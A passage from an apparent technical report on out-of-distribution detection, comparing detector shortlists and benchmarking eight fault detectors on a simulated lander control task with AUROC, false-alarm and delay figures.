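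More than half of that improvement came from having several detectors to choose from. For OOD data at middle distance, the average shortfall in AUGRC was 3.56 for the fixed detector, 1.38 for random shortlists of the same size and 0.88 for the predicted shortlists. The builder would still have to choose a detector from the shortlist without knowing which was best. On fine-tuned transformers and ImageNet classifiers, the predictor did about as well as a random shortlist.

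### Results on a control task

In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights of the simulated lander and tested each on nine faults, with 20 flights per fault. The faults included noisy or delayed sensor readings, a stuck engine and changes in how the lander moves. The table gives averages over the faults. The false-alarm rate is measured at the threshold where a detector catches 95% of the faulty time steps, and the delay is the number of steps before the first alarm at the detector's own threshold.

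| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent time steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Disagreement between several models | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Divergence of similar trajectories | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
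| Accumulated deviation | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

The autoencoder comes fifth and is not the best detector for any of the faults. Its false-alarm rate averages 67%. At that rate, if 1% of time steps were faulty, only about 1.4% of its alarms would be correct. But the rate ranges from 3% for the easiest fault to 95% for the hardest, so the autoencoder is useful for only some faults. The small gaps between third, fourth and fifth place mean little, because the experiment covers only one simulated task and one trained controller.

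The two leading detectors use information about how states follow one another, which matters most when every individual state looks normal. To simulate delayed sensor readings, Mittag and colleagues replaced each reading with one from up to ten steps earlier. The best detector had an AUROC of only 0.697 on this fault. An autoencoder that examines one state at a time has almost nothing to detect, because each delayed reading is normal except for its timing.
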